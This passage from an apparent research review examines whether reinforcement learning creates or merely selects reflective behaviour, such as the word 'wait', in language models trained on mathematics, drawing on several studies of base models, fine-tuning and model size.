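| Qwen2.5-32B | Hard | Detailed | 0.001 | 45.9% → 61.9% | High throughout |

In Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-Math-7B and Mistral-Small-24B, enumeration also rose three- to fourfold, and the increase in these behaviours closely tracked the increase in the length of responses that ended without being cut off. DeepSeek-Math-7B's responses, for example, grew from about 300 to more than 1,200 tokens in 80 training steps.

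Most pairs of rows differ in more than the base model, but two pairs share all the listed settings. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.1 had the same problems, prompt and KL coefficient, but only Llama began to verify more often. In the other pair, Mistral-Small-24B started with almost no reflection and gained a great deal, while Qwen2.5-32B started with plenty and barely changed. The base model is the most likely cause of these differences, although each comparison uses only one run per model.

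Mistral-7B-v0.1 also suggests that a model can become much better at grade-school math problems without learning to check its work. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 21.2% to 75.0% and its responses grew longer, but reflection stayed rare.

GPT-4o sometimes labels ordinary calculation as verification, which mainly casts doubt on the results for the weaker base models. Mistral-Small-24B solved 43.6% of the MATH-500 problems before training. One printed response from the trained model also contains clear reflection. The model substitutes its first solution into the original expression, finds that it fails, writes "let's try another possibility" and reaches the correct answer.

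### Zero RL without "wait"

Kou and colleagues studied the word "wait" rather than reflection itself. They collected 18 zero-RL runs, 14 released by other teams and four of their own. The runs started from nine base models that wrote "wait" fewer than 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 of the 18 runs the trained model still used "wait" below that rate.

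After training, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B wrote "wait" only four times in about 2.38 million tokens, and its base model never wrote it in about 424,000. Nearly all of this model's matches for Hu and colleagues' five reflection keywords must therefore come from the other four. Accuracy rose from 10.8% to 91.4% with training, but part of that gain comes from the template. The same base model scored 50.4% in the setup that Kou and colleagues used for SimpleRL-Zoo's version.

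Training may have sampled "wait" even though the base model's count was zero. Zero occurrences in 424,000 tokens are compatible with a true rate of up to about nine per million. At that rate, a training step with 8,192 responses of 500 tokens each would contain about 35 uses of the word. The result therefore suggests that using "wait" did little to increase reward, or that RL had too few examples to make the word common.

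The 18 runs also cover a narrow range of models, with 17 starting from Qwen models and one from Mistral-Small-24B. Kou and colleagues included a released model only if it reached at least half its published accuracy in their tests and hit the length limit in fewer than 20% of its responses. This excluded SimpleRL-Zoo's versions of DeepSeek-Math-7B and Mistral-7B. They didn't write "wait" either, but they performed so poorly in the tests that this is weak evidence.

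#### The disagreement over Mistral-Small-24B

The two teams' findings on SimpleRL-Zoo's version of Mistral-Small-24B seem to conflict. Zeng and colleagues report that reflection rose from almost nothing to about half of all responses, while Kou and colleagues found seven instances of "wait" in 1.5 million tokens. The few genuine uses were all "But wait!" after the final answer, and the rest were inside meaningless strings of tokens.

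The two findings are compatible, because a model can reflect without using the word "wait". For example, "Let's try another possibility" introduces a real second attempt but would not add to a count of "wait". If the responses in the sample averaged 1,000 tokens and half of them contained reflection, about 750 responses would have contained reflection, with almost no use of "wait" among them.

The judge may also have overstated the rise. Kou and colleagues found elsewhere that a weaker judge's labels showed the opposite trend from human labels, and nobody has published human labels for this model from before and after training. The teams also used different problems, and OlympiadBench probably calls for more checking than MATH-500. The failed substitution example makes it unlikely that judge error explains the whole increase, but the 50% figure could be far off.

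#### The one exception

"Wait" did become common in one run, which started from Qwen3-4B-Base and was part of General-Reasoner, a 2025 project by Ma and colleagues. The base model wrote the word once in about 434,000 tokens. After RL it appeared 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, more than 100 times as often. Most uses introduced corrections, such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here. Let's re-examine." The rate ranged from 0.14 to 0.37 depending on how Kou and colleagues sampled the responses, but it was always above their threshold.

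General-Reasoner's other runs suggest that the base model contributed to this. The project also trained Qwen3-14B-Base, in which "wait" rose from zero to 0.04 per 1,000 tokens, just below the threshold. The word did not appear in the project's two runs on Qwen2.5 models. Kou and colleagues suspect that the word was latent in Qwen3, whose pretraining included a stage with more reasoning and synthetic data. It isn't clear whether those data contained reasoning traces, which are worked solutions that include a model's intermediate reasoning and false starts.

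However, the base model cannot be the whole explanation. When Kou and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with their own GRPO setup, the frequency of "wait" rose from 0.02 to 0.08 per 1,000 tokens by step 100, then fell to 0.03 by step 400.

### How "wait" gets into a base model

The Allen Institute for AI released checkpoints from each stage of OLMo-3's pretraining, so researchers can trace when the model began to produce the word "wait" often. Checkpoints from the first and longest stage produced it at most 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens. The rate rose to 4.03 after mid-training, a later stage on a more selective mixture of data, and to 4.94 in the finished base model, before any RL.

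The mid-training data included reasoning traces, which are the likely source of the word "wait" in the model's output. Kou and colleagues linked the word's appearance to a training stage but not to particular documents, so the evidence is circumstantial. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 0.1% to 35.7% in the same stage. Human annotators judged 15 of 27 instances of "wait" from the mid-trained model to be reflective, compared with 2 of 27 from the earlier stage.

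Other recent base models also use reflective words. Xiaomi's MiMo-7B-Base writes "wait" 4.95 times per 1,000 tokens, and SmolLM3-3B-Base writes it 4.18 times. Both had reasoning data in their pretraining. The four Qwen3.5 base models that Kou and colleagues tested write it between 0.93 and 1.96 times, while the Qwen2.5 models used in most of the early replications hardly ever do. Two teams that both start from a base model with no fine-tuning can therefore run quite different experiments, because one model's pretraining data included thousands of examples of reflection, while the other's may have included few.

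The choice of base model could also explain why DeepSeek saw a surge in the word "wait" when most replications did not. DeepSeek-V3-Base already used the word in at least one of the responses Liu and colleagues printed. But this explanation is still a guess, because their keyword count leaves out "wait" and so doesn't show how often the base model used it.

### What RL does to a word the model already uses

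Even when a base model already uses "wait" often, it doesn't fully determine how often the trained model will. In OLMo-3 RL-Zero, the rate of "wait" rose from about 5 to 12.7 per 1,000 tokens, with a peak of 17.0 at step 1,900. In MiMo's zero-RL run, it rose from 4.95 to 6.62.

An increase in "wait" does not mean a proportional increase in reflection. In OLMo-3 RL-Zero, the word's rate increased most on easy problems, from 4.6 to 17.1 on GSM8K, compared with 5.0 to 7.4 on AIME 2024. If the model wrote "wait" only when it needed to reconsider something, one would expect a larger increase on hard problems. In one late response, the model writes "Wait, 2 is 2/1", which restates a correct value. Some of the increase is probably verbal habit, even though the model also became better at writing the word after planted errors.

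Kou and colleagues then trained the OLMo-3 base model with their own GRPO setup for 400 steps, once with a small KL penalty and once without. The table shows the rate of "wait" as a multiple of the base model's rate. The last column leaves out responses cut off at the length limit.

| Run from the OLMo-3 base model | KL coefficient | Step 200, all responses | Step 400, all responses | Step 400, finished responses |
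|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 RL-Zero | None | 1.24 | 1.58 | 1.70 |
| Kou and colleagues, no penalty | None | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Kou and colleagues, small penalty | 0.001 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 1.13 |

The run without a penalty clearly did not make the word more frequent. The result with the penalty is less clear, because the word's rate was flat across all responses but slightly higher among finished ones. Kou and colleagues classed this run as undetermined under criteria they had set in advance.

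Their abstract contrasts the released recipes with "KL-free GRPO", which makes the missing KL penalty look like the cause. It can't be the cause for OLMo-3. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute's report on the models, its RL recipe has no KL penalty either. The recipe differs from standard GRPO in several other ways:

- It discards groups of rollouts that all earned the same reward and samples replacements, so every batch keeps its full size.
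- It averages the loss over all tokens in the batch instead of within each response first.
- It sets the upper clipping limit higher than the lower one, so a token can gain more probability in a single update.
- It does not divide advantages by the standard deviation of the group.
- It caps a correction for mismatches between the model that generates the responses and the model that learns from them.

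The training problems also differ. The Allen Institute drew mathematics problems from several collections, including Open-Reasoner-Zero's, while Kou and colleagues used MATH for their runs on Qwen models. Kou and colleagues don't list all the settings of their recipe, so the number of rollouts, the learning rate or the batch size could differ too. A step may therefore involve more training in one run than in the other, which weakens even the comparison at equal step counts.

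Some of these differences are plausible causes. The higher clipping limit makes it easier for an uncommon word to spread, and a broader set of problems might give the model more mistakes to correct. But no experiment has changed these settings one at a time, starting from a base model that already uses "wait". Kou and colleagues planned to test the KL penalty and length pressure this way but did not run the experiment. MiMo's smaller increase doesn't identify the cause either, because its base model and recipe were both different.

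A training recipe's effect on "Wait," also depends on how the model learned the word. Kou and colleagues briefly fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to use "Wait," and then erased it with their GRPO setup. With the same setup on OLMo-3, the word's rate stayed between 0.81 and 1.13 times its original value. One possible reason is that the word was already tied to errors in OLMo-3 before RL, whereas in the fine-tuned Qwen model it may have been only a way to start a sentence.

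### Whether RL selects reflection or creates it

Researchers disagree about what these results imply for RL in general. Some think RL changes how often and when a model uses behaviours it already has, while others think it creates behaviours that the base model lacked.

The most direct evidence for selection comes from Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They tried to make base models perform like their trained versions without changing any weights. They sorted the sentences in each trained model's reasoning into 5 to 15 types, based on the model's activations. For each type, they found a steering vector, which pushes the base model towards that kind of reasoning when added to its activations. The base model then wrote the solutions. Wherever the two models predicted different next tokens, the trained model's activations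 determined which vector to add.

For four Open-Reasoner-Zero models, steering only about 5 to 12% of the base model's tokens closed about 76% of the accuracy gap between the base and trained models. For four models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, steering closed only 11% of the gap. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, whereas imitation teaches it new ones.

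Controls on two of the RL-trained models support part of this conclusion. Choosing the type of reasoning at random reduced the recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%, and replacing the vectors with random ones made the base model perform worse than it did without steering. The gains therefore depend on steering the model towards the right type of reasoning, not just on disturbing it.

The evidence has three important limits. The trained model helps the base model wherever the two disagree, including on when to act, so the base model isn't reasoning on its own. Steering also closed less of the gap on harder tasks, with only 49% to 60% closed on the two sets of MATH problems for the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models. Finally, all four RL-trained models started from Qwen2.5, which already reflects before RL. The experiment does not include Mistral-Small-24B, the strongest candidate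 for a model in which RL created reflection.

Zeng and colleagues argue that RL created new behavior in Mistral-Small-24B. In addition to observing a rise in reflection, they measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* responses is correct. If RL only made the base model's good responses more frequent, the base model should catch up given many attempts. On two sets of competition problems, the trained model stayed 13 to 30 percentage points ahead, even when both models had up to 128 attempts per problem. They take this as strong evidence that RL does more than rerank existing responses.

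But selection can also produce such a gap. Suppose that a solution takes five moves in a row and the base model gets each one right 30% of the time. It completes the solution in about 0.24% of attempts and has a 27% chance of doing so at least once in 128 attempts. If training raises the success rate of each move to 80%, the model completes the solution in 33% of attempts and is almost certain to do so at least once in 128. The gap at 128 attempts is more than 70 points, although the trained model uses no move that the base model lacked. Whether the full solution counts as new depends partly on the definition. Pass@k also can't show whether reflection produced the gain, because it measures only accuracy.

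Mistral-Small-24B's near-zero starting rate is similarly weak evidence that RL created reflection. If the base model reflected in 0.2% of its responses, the rate would be barely visible on a chart, but each training step would still include about 16 reflective responses that RL could have reinforced. To show convincingly that RL created the behaviour, researchers would have to sample about as many responses from the base model as a training run generates and find no reflection in the successful ones.

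*Ring-Zero* (2026), which scales zero RL to a model with a trillion parameters, is another possible example of creation. Kou and colleagues cite it as a report of self-verification emerging through RL. Its base model rarely writes step-by-step solutions, because the tokens that make up reasoning have very low probabilities. To address this, the first stage of training lets every token contribute to the update, whereas standard PPO clipping can exclude a token once its probability has changed too much. The loss also gives long correct responses more weight, so some growth in length is built in. Because this method amplifies rare behaviour, selection could also explain the result, since it only requires that the base model already show the behaviour occasionally.

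Selection is therefore the better-supported explanation for reflection in the replications, most clearly for Qwen2.5, though the case of Mistral-Small-24B remains unresolved. A stronger test would change how often a model reflects before RL and keep the rest of the training the same, as Gandhi and colleagues did by fine-tuning Llama.

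## Fine-tuning a model before reinforcement learning

Many developers fine-tune a model to imitate written examples before they start RL. DeepSeek did this for DeepSeek-R1, the model it released alongside R1-Zero. According to the 2026 survey by Hu and colleagues, DeepSeek found that RL alone was slow and produced poorly structured responses that mixed languages, and that fine-tuning first fixed these problems and improved performance. Fine-tuning can also add or remove reflection, though that has little to do with why DeepSeek used it.

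Fine-tuning raises the probability of each token in the examples, given the text before it. Suppose a model retries in 40% of its responses, and its developers fine-tune it on solutions of which 10% contain a retry. At most points where the model might have retried, the examples continue to the next step, so retrying becomes less likely. With enough training, the share of responses with a retry falls towards 10%. The same examples would raise the share towards 10% in a model that almost never retries. RL then starts from the share that fine-tuning produced.

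### Teaching Llama to backtrack

Gandhi and colleagues began with two base models of similar size, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They trained both on Countdown for 250 steps, using TinyZero's code and reward. At each step, the model generated four responses to each of 256 problems.

Both models started with similarly low accuracy. Around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and more accurate. Qwen finished at about 60% accuracy and Llama at about 30%.

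The team had GPT-4o-mini count four behaviours in the responses: verification, backtracking, subgoal setting and backward chaining. Backward chaining means working back from the goal, for example by looking for a number that divides the target. Before RL, Qwen showed more of all four than Llama. During RL, Qwen verified and backtracked more as its accuracy rose, while Llama did little of either throughout.

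Late in training, Qwen stopped writing comments such as "8\*35 is 280 which is too high" and simply tried one combination after another until it found the answer. It was still searching, but a judge that looks for explicit checks could miss this.

The two models differ in much more than how often they reflect, so the comparison doesn't show that reflection caused the gap. Gandhi and colleagues therefore changed Llama's behaviour before RL. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write solutions to 1,200 Countdown puzzles in each of five styles. One style used all four behaviours, one used only backtracking, and the other three combined backtracking with one other behaviour. They told Claude not to use any behaviour outside the chosen style. They then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 solutions in a given style, in five passes, and ran RL as before.

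After fine-tuning on Claude's solutions, Llama improved substantially, matching or exceeding Qwen's original performance. But the solutions could also have helped by showing Llama the answer format or making its responses longer. The team tested these explanations with examples that had no reasoning, and separately tested whether the examples needed correct answers.

| Examples used to fine-tune Llama | Accuracy on Countdown after RL |
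|---|---|
| None | About 30% |
| Empty reasoning section | About 30–35% |
| Placeholder tokens, as long as the four-behaviour solutions | About 30–35% |
| All four behaviours | Similar to Qwen or better |
| All four behaviours, wrong answers only | Same as with the standard four-behaviour set |

Familiarity with the format and room for more tokens were not enough. The examples with empty reasoning even harmed Qwen, which stopped exploring the behaviours it had shown before.

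Fine-tuning on solutions with wrong answers can help because these solutions can still show the model how to try a combination, compare it with the target and start again. RL then reinforces the retries that end in a right answer, so retries don't have to succeed often at first.

These controls don't isolate the effect of reflection, because the empty and placeholder examples contain no reasoning, while Claude's solutions contain ordinary arithmetic as well as reflection. A fairer control would use solutions that work through each puzzle step by step without checking or backtracking.

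#### Reflection from general mathematical text

The team's next experiment, which used a collection of mathematical web pages called OpenWebMath, comes closer to that control. Gandhi and colleagues used Qwen2.5-32B to search for the four behaviours in 200,000 documents sampled from OpenWebMath and a similar collection, FineMath. Backtracking and verification were uncommon even in these texts, possibly because people usually publish finished solutions without their failed attempts.

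The team then built one training set from OpenWebMath documents that contained the behaviours and another from documents with little sign of them. Qwen2.5-32B rewrote each document as a question, a thinking process and an answer. Each set contained 8.3 million tokens. The team continued Llama's pretraining separately on each set, then trained both resulting models on Countdown with RL.

After training on the reflective set, Llama reached accuracy comparable to Qwen's and kept using the behaviours throughout RL. It improved only a little with the other set and behaved much like the original Llama. Since both sets contain mathematics in the same format, this is better evidence that reflection caused the improvement. It also shows that behaviours learned from general mathematical text can carry over to a number puzzle.

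However, the experiment varied the rewriting instructions as well as the filtering. For the reflective set, the team instructed Qwen2.5-32B to include the target behaviours in the rewritten reasoning, but it gave no such instruction for the other set. Llama therefore learned partly from reflection that another model had written or made more explicit. Selecting reflective web pages without rewriting them might work less well.

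#### What RL keeps

After Llama learned all four behaviours through fine-tuning, RL strengthened backtracking and verification but reduced subgoal setting and backward chaining. However, these last two behaviours persisted when Llama had learned them alongside only backtracking.

One possible explanation is that a model with all four behaviours used checking in some rollouts on a puzzle and backward chaining in others, so RL could reinforce whichever succeeded more often. If nearly every rollout combined backtracking with backward chaining, RL could not reinforce one over the other in this way. Gandhi and colleagues did not test this explanation. They do expect the useful behaviours to depend on the task, and trying a combination, checking it and trying another works very well in Countdown.

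### Fine-tuning on short solutions

In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning a model before RL made RL less effective. Reflection increased greatly when they applied RL directly to the base model Mistral-Small-24B. In a separate experiment, they first fine-tuned this model for 100 or 500 steps on about 15,000 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems. The solutions came from NuminaMath, a large collection of worked mathematics problems. They were high-quality but short, and were not written by models that produce long chains of thought.

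The fine-tuned models started RL with much higher accuracy, but the base model went on to reach higher accuracy and produce longer responses. The difference was greater after 500 steps of fine-tuning than after 100.

GPT-4o's labels show a similar pattern for reflection. When the model was fine-tuned for 100 steps before RL, its verification, backtracking and enumeration peaked at lower levels than in the run that started from the base model. When it was fine-tuned for 500 steps, verification and enumeration also declined significantly in the later stages of RL.

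Zeng and colleagues repeated the test with OpenHermes-2.5, a general collection of instructions and responses. The table gives percent accuracy after RL, from the checkpoint with the best average in the first 100 iterations. The average covers six benchmarks, and the table shows three of them.

| Fine-tuning steps before RL | Average | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.6 | 92.0 | 70.6 | 16.7 |
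| 10 | 48.2 | 93.0 | 69.4 | 10.4 |
| 20 | 44.6 | 92.6 | 65.2 | 6.7 |
| 200 | 38.9 | 90.3 | 59.0 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 34.4 | 88.9 | 48.8 | 2.5 |
| 4,000 | 34.0 | 87.7 | 52.0 | 2.1 |

Much of the loss in accuracy came early in fine-tuning. The first 20 steps, which used about 10,000 examples, lowered accuracy by 5 percentage points, while going from 1,000 to 4,000 steps made almost no difference. Accuracy barely fell on grade-school problems but fell sharply on competition problems.

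A loss of checking could produce this pattern, since a long solution has more steps where an error can occur. But this test measured only accuracy. The model may also have forgotten some mathematics, or its responses may have become too similar. Zeng and colleagues favour an explanation similar to the last, that fine-tuning limits how freely the model explores. If a model has learned one standard way to solve a problem, its eight rollouts will often all succeed or all fail, which gives GRPO little training signal.

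### Why fine-tuning helped Llama and hurt Mistral

The opposite results are most likely due to the content of the examples. Claude's solutions to Countdown contained failed attempts and corrections, while short solutions to mathematics problems usually go straight to the answer. Gandhi and colleagues' controls support this explanation. The two sets made from OpenWebMath had the same size and format, but only the reflective one brought Llama up to Qwen's level.

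Fine-tuning on short solutions could delay reflection even in Mistral-Small-24B, which rarely reflected to begin with. Fine-tuning could make reflection rarer still, and rarer behaviours spread more slowly under RL. Nobody has measured the model's rate of reflection precisely enough to check whether it fell.

The amount of fine-tuning may also have contributed. Five passes over 1,000 solutions make 5,000 examples, about as many as Mistral saw in ten steps on OpenHermes, which lowered its score by only 1.4 points. The two projects also used different tasks and models of very different sizes. To isolate the effect of the solutions' content, researchers would need to fine-tune one copy of Mistral-Small-24B on short solutions and another on reflective solutions to the same problems, with the same number of training tokens, and then run identical RL on both. Zeng and colleagues suggest using long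 chains of thought for future fine-tuning but did not test this.

According to the survey by Hu and colleagues, Cai and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning on longer reasoning with frequent backtracking made later RL more stable. They also found that problems with larger search spaces needed examples with more backtracking.

Developers can also filter out reflection without meaning to. To compare fine-tuning with RL, Xie and colleagues fine-tuned their model on the shortest correct responses sampled from it. Abandoning one attempt and starting another usually makes a response longer, so this selection favours solutions without retries. Fine-tuning improved test accuracy only slightly and made the model more likely to fail on altered versions of training puzzles it had solved. RL produced higher test accuracy with much less of this memorisation. Xie and colleagues did not measure reflection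 in the fine-tuned model or follow the fine-tuning with RL.

### Starting from an instruction-tuned model

Companies also train their instruction-tuned models on examples, but outsiders rarely know how many of those examples contained reflection. The effect of starting from such a model is therefore harder to predict than the effect of fine-tuning on a known set of solutions.

Xie and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B with its instruction-tuned version on Knights and Knaves puzzles. Accuracy, reward and response length changed in nearly the same way for both models during reinforcement learning, though the base model's responses lengthened faster and the tuned model stayed slightly more accurate. They conclude that fine-tuning first is helpful but not necessary.

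The small difference may reflect the starting points. Before RL, the base model solved 14% of the puzzles, and the long-context tuned version that Xie and colleagues used for their main run solved 19%. After RL, the tuned version solved 89%. Neither these scores nor the faster growth in the base model's response length shows whether either starting point led to more reflection.

Three factors may explain the apparent conflict with the harm that Zeng and colleagues found. Alibaba's instruction data may have contained more step-by-step reasoning than OpenHermes-2.5 does, Qwen2.5 reflected before tuning, and Knights and Knaves puzzles call for backtracking.

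*TinyZero* includes a similar comparison on Countdown with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Users following its instructions prepare the data again to fit the tuned model's chat format, so the template changes along with the model. Even a clear difference between the two runs could therefore come from the model, the template, or both.

Kou and colleagues provide evidence only on the word "wait". In a training run that another developer had started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which did not use the word, its frequency stayed below 0.01 per 1,000 tokens at all eight checkpoints. Instruction tuning can also remove the word. The base version of OLMo-2 7B, an earlier model from the Allen Institute, used it 0.16 times per 1,000 tokens, but it did not appear in samples from the fine-tuned version or the two later versions built on that version.

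### Whether planted habits survive RL

Fine-tuning a model on reasoning traces reliably makes it write the word "wait". Kou and colleagues examined 14 models fine-tuned this way, some of which also had RL afterwards. The starting models did not use the word, but 13 of the fine-tuned models wrote it at least 0.5 times per 1,000 tokens. The exception, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, instead began many sentences with "but" and "perhaps", which suggests that models copy the particular phrases in their training examples.

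However, RL does not always preserve the word. When the team planted it in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the model learned from a few hundred solutions to open sentences with "Wait," but stopped doing so during RL. Kou and colleagues had predicted that RL would make the word more common. The table compares this experiment with models whose developers had fine-tuned them on reasoning traces.

| Model | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens before RL | After RL |
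|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 64 planted examples | 1.60 | Below 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 512 planted examples | 7.52 | 0 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 1.56 | 2.58 |
| MiMo-7B | 3.77 | 6.65 |
| OLMo-3 7B Think | 3.86 | 4.52 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B Think | 4.52 | 4.23 |

Kou and colleagues conclude that RL penalised the word itself. Pressure to write shorter responses was not the main cause, since the word also nearly disappeared when the team raised the length limit. The run with 64 examples supports this, because only 18.5% of its responses hit the limit before RL.

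It may instead have removed the whole style of writing that the examples had taught. If responses in that style failed more often, every habit that belonged to it would have become less likely. Three results fit this explanation:

- Average response length fell from 2,466 to 767 tokens.
- Final accuracy was 77.6%, close to the 74% that the same base model reached in two runs without planted examples.
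- When the planted opener was the neutral word "Next,", RL removed about 88% of that too.

The "Wait," planted in the Qwen model by fine-tuning may also have been only a way to begin a sentence, whereas the revision markers of OLMo-3 7B Think already had some connection to errors before RL. In the planted-error test, the OLMo markers' $d'$, which measures how well they separate wrong steps from right ones, was 0.82 before RL and 1.02 afterwards. Running the same test on the fine-tuned Qwen model before RL would show whether its "Wait," was also connected to errors.

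OLMo-3 7B Think was fine-tuned for at least 43,000 steps, which may make its habits harder to displace. But habits learned from a few examples can also last. Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on only 1,000 solutions, and RL strengthened the backtracking and verification it had learned from them, which helped it find correct answers on Countdown. A habit learned in fine-tuning therefore seems more likely to last if it helps the model earn rewards than if it is merely frequent when RL begins.

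This comparison has a weakness, because Gandhi and colleagues counted behaviours while Kou and colleagues counted a word.

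## How model size affects reflection

Like fine-tuning, model size could change how often a model checks its work before RL starts. A larger model's checks could also be more accurate. Four projects trained models of several sizes, from 0.5 billion parameters to a trillion, but only Zeng and colleagues measured reflection at each size.

### Small models on Countdown

For TinyZero, Pan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on Countdown. The smallest model guessed an equation and stopped. The models with 1.5 billion parameters or more learned to search, check their results and revise them, and they scored much higher. The team is slightly more cautious in its setup instructions, which mention sophisticated reasoning only for models with 3 billion parameters or more.

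These descriptions of the models' behaviour don't show how often each model checked its work. The threshold also applies only to Qwen2.5 on this puzzle. When Gandhi and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown with the same code, it rarely verified or backtracked, although it was twice the size of the smallest successful Qwen model.

Checking is also unusually easy in Countdown because the target is in the prompt, so the model only has to compare two numbers. In competition mathematics, checking an answer can be as hard as finding it, so checking could become useful at a quite different model size.

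### The Qwen series in mathematics

Zeng and colleagues trained five general-purpose Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems. The table shows each model's average accuracy on six benchmarks before and after training. "Medium" problems come from levels 1 to 4 of MATH and "hard" ones from levels 3 to 5.

| Model | Training problems | Prompt | KL coefficient | Accuracy | Behaviours according to GPT-4o |
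|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Medium | Simple | 0.0001 | 12.1% → 20.9% | Subgoal setting up four- to fivefold, some growth in verification |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Hard | Simple | 0.0001 | 18.5% → 36.1% | Subgoal setting up four- to fivefold, some growth in verification |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hard | Detailed | 0.0001 | 40.3% → 55.2% | Strong from the start, little change |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Hard | Detailed | 0.0001 | 43.2% → 56.8% | Little change in subgoal setting |
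| Qwen2.5-32B | Hard | Detailed | 0.001 | 45.9% → 61.9% | Strong from the start, little change |

The two smallest models mainly learned to split a problem into steps, which is not reflection. Their verification also increased noticeably, while verification in the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models hardly changed. RL therefore seems to have added more reflection to the small models, but only because the large ones already showed plenty of it.

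Even the growth in reflection in the small models is uncertain. On OlympiadBench, the source of the labelled responses, the 0.5-billion-parameter model solved only 2.8% of the problems before training and 8.9% afterwards. It may mostly have been learning to write out its calculations, which GPT-4o can mislabel as verification.

Accuracy did not follow the same pattern as reflection. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gained the most accuracy, 17.6 percentage points. The 32-billion-parameter model gained the second most, 16.0 points, although its reflection barely changed.

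Hu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes for Open-Reasoner-Zero. Average response length grew during training at every size, with some fluctuations at 32 billion parameters. Final accuracy rose steeply with size:

| Model size | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 1.0% | 0.2% | 31.0% |
| 1.5B | 3.5% | 1.0% | 58.0% |
| 7B | 17.9% | 15.6% | 81.4% |
| 32B | 48.1% | 36.0% | 92.2% |

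Hu and colleagues did not compare reflection across the four sizes, and longer responses or higher scores do not establish that a model reflects more. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), which covers Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, reports that larger models use compute and data more efficiently in RL, although the advantage levels off. A larger model could therefore improve faster without checking its work more often.

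The word "wait" does not become more common with model size. Kou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and neither used the word at the end of training. In General-Reasoner's runs on Qwen3, the word became common in the 4-billion-parameter model but not in the 14-billion-parameter model.

Among the newer Qwen3.5 base models, the rate of "wait" falls as size increases, from 1.96 per 1,000 tokens at 0.8 billion parameters to 1.31 at 2 billion, 1.15 at 4 billion and 0.93 at 9 billion. Alibaba's later training lowered the rate in the two smaller models and raised it in the two larger ones. This could mean that larger models benefit more from using the word, but the later training was not zero RL and may have included written examples of reflection.

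### From 104 billion parameters to a trillion

*Ring-Zero*, which trained two base models from the same family, makes the strongest claim about size. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The smaller uses 7.4 billion of its 104 billion parameters, and the larger uses 63 billion of its one trillion. The smaller model's computation per token is therefore closer to that of a conventional 7-billion-parameter model than its total size suggests.

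In the first stage of training, the team generated 16 rollouts per problem and gave one point for a correct answer and one for following the required layout. It used a small KL penalty and gradually raised the length limit from about 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. The larger model reached 89.1% on AIME 2024 after 3,600 steps, while the smaller one reached 71.7% after 5,200 steps.

The team reports that the 104-billion-parameter model needed a hand-designed reward to encourage self-verification and structured formatting, while the trillion-parameter model developed both without one. The evidence for self-verification at the larger size is a single selected response. In it, the model calculates how much liquid a horizontal cylindrical tank holds when filled to a depth of 2 feet, compares its result with a standard formula, rechecks an integral and concludes that "all methods agree". The answer is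 correct, and the checks do not change it.

This example shows that the trained model can verify its work, but not that RL or model size created the habit. *Ring-Zero* does not report how often either trained model or its base model checks its own work, so the larger base model may already have done so occasionally. The paper suggests that some of the trained model's informal comments, such as "Wait, but I might have a brain fart here", come from internet forums in the pretraining data.

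The role of the hand-designed reward is also unclear. The team says the accuracy comparison used identical training configurations, so this reward was presumably used in separate experiments. Without measurements from the 104-billion-parameter model with and without the reward, it's hard to know whether the model never verified, verified too rarely for the team's purposes, or presented its checks less clearly.

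TinyZero's much smaller models learned to check their work spontaneously, which suggests that 104 billion parameters are not too few for this. The two projects differ in pretraining data, task and what their teams counted as verification, and any of these could matter more than the number of parameters.

### Why size could matter

A larger model may produce successful checks more often, which gives RL more to reinforce. To see what this depends on, suppose a model's first answer is right with probability $p$. When it checks, it rejects a wrong answer with probability $h$ and a right one with probability $e$. After a rejection, it tries once more, again with probability $p$ of success.

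Without the check, the success rate is $b = p$. With it, the model succeeds if it accepts a right first answer, or if it rejects its first answer and gets the second one right:

$$a = p(1-e) + [pe + (1-p)h]\,p$$

Subtracting $b$ leaves

$$a-b = p(1-p)(h-e)$$

Checking helps only if the model rejects wrong answers more often than right ones. Even then, it helps little if the model almost never solves the problem, because the second attempt will probably fail too. It also helps little if the model almost always solves the problem, because there is little to correct.

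Suppose two hypothetical models attempt the same problems. The small model is right 5% of the time, and its check rejects 50% of wrong answers and 40% of right ones. Checking raises its accuracy by about half a percentage point. The large model is right 40% of the time, and its check rejects 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, so checking raises its accuracy by about 17 points. When checks are rare, their average advantage is about 16 times as large in the large model, even after GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If the large model also checks more often initially, checking spreads even faster.

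Zeng and colleagues print a response in which the trained 0.5-billion-parameter model checks its work unreliably. The model has to add up the roots of an equation, which it correctly rewrites as $5x^3 - 6x^2 + 24x + 1 = 0$. It tests $x=-1$, gets −34 and rejects it. It then tests $x=1/5$ and gets 140/25, but writes that this equals zero and accepts 1/5 as a root. The three roots it ends up with still add up to 6/5, the correct sum, so an outcome reward would give the whole response full credit, including the failed check.

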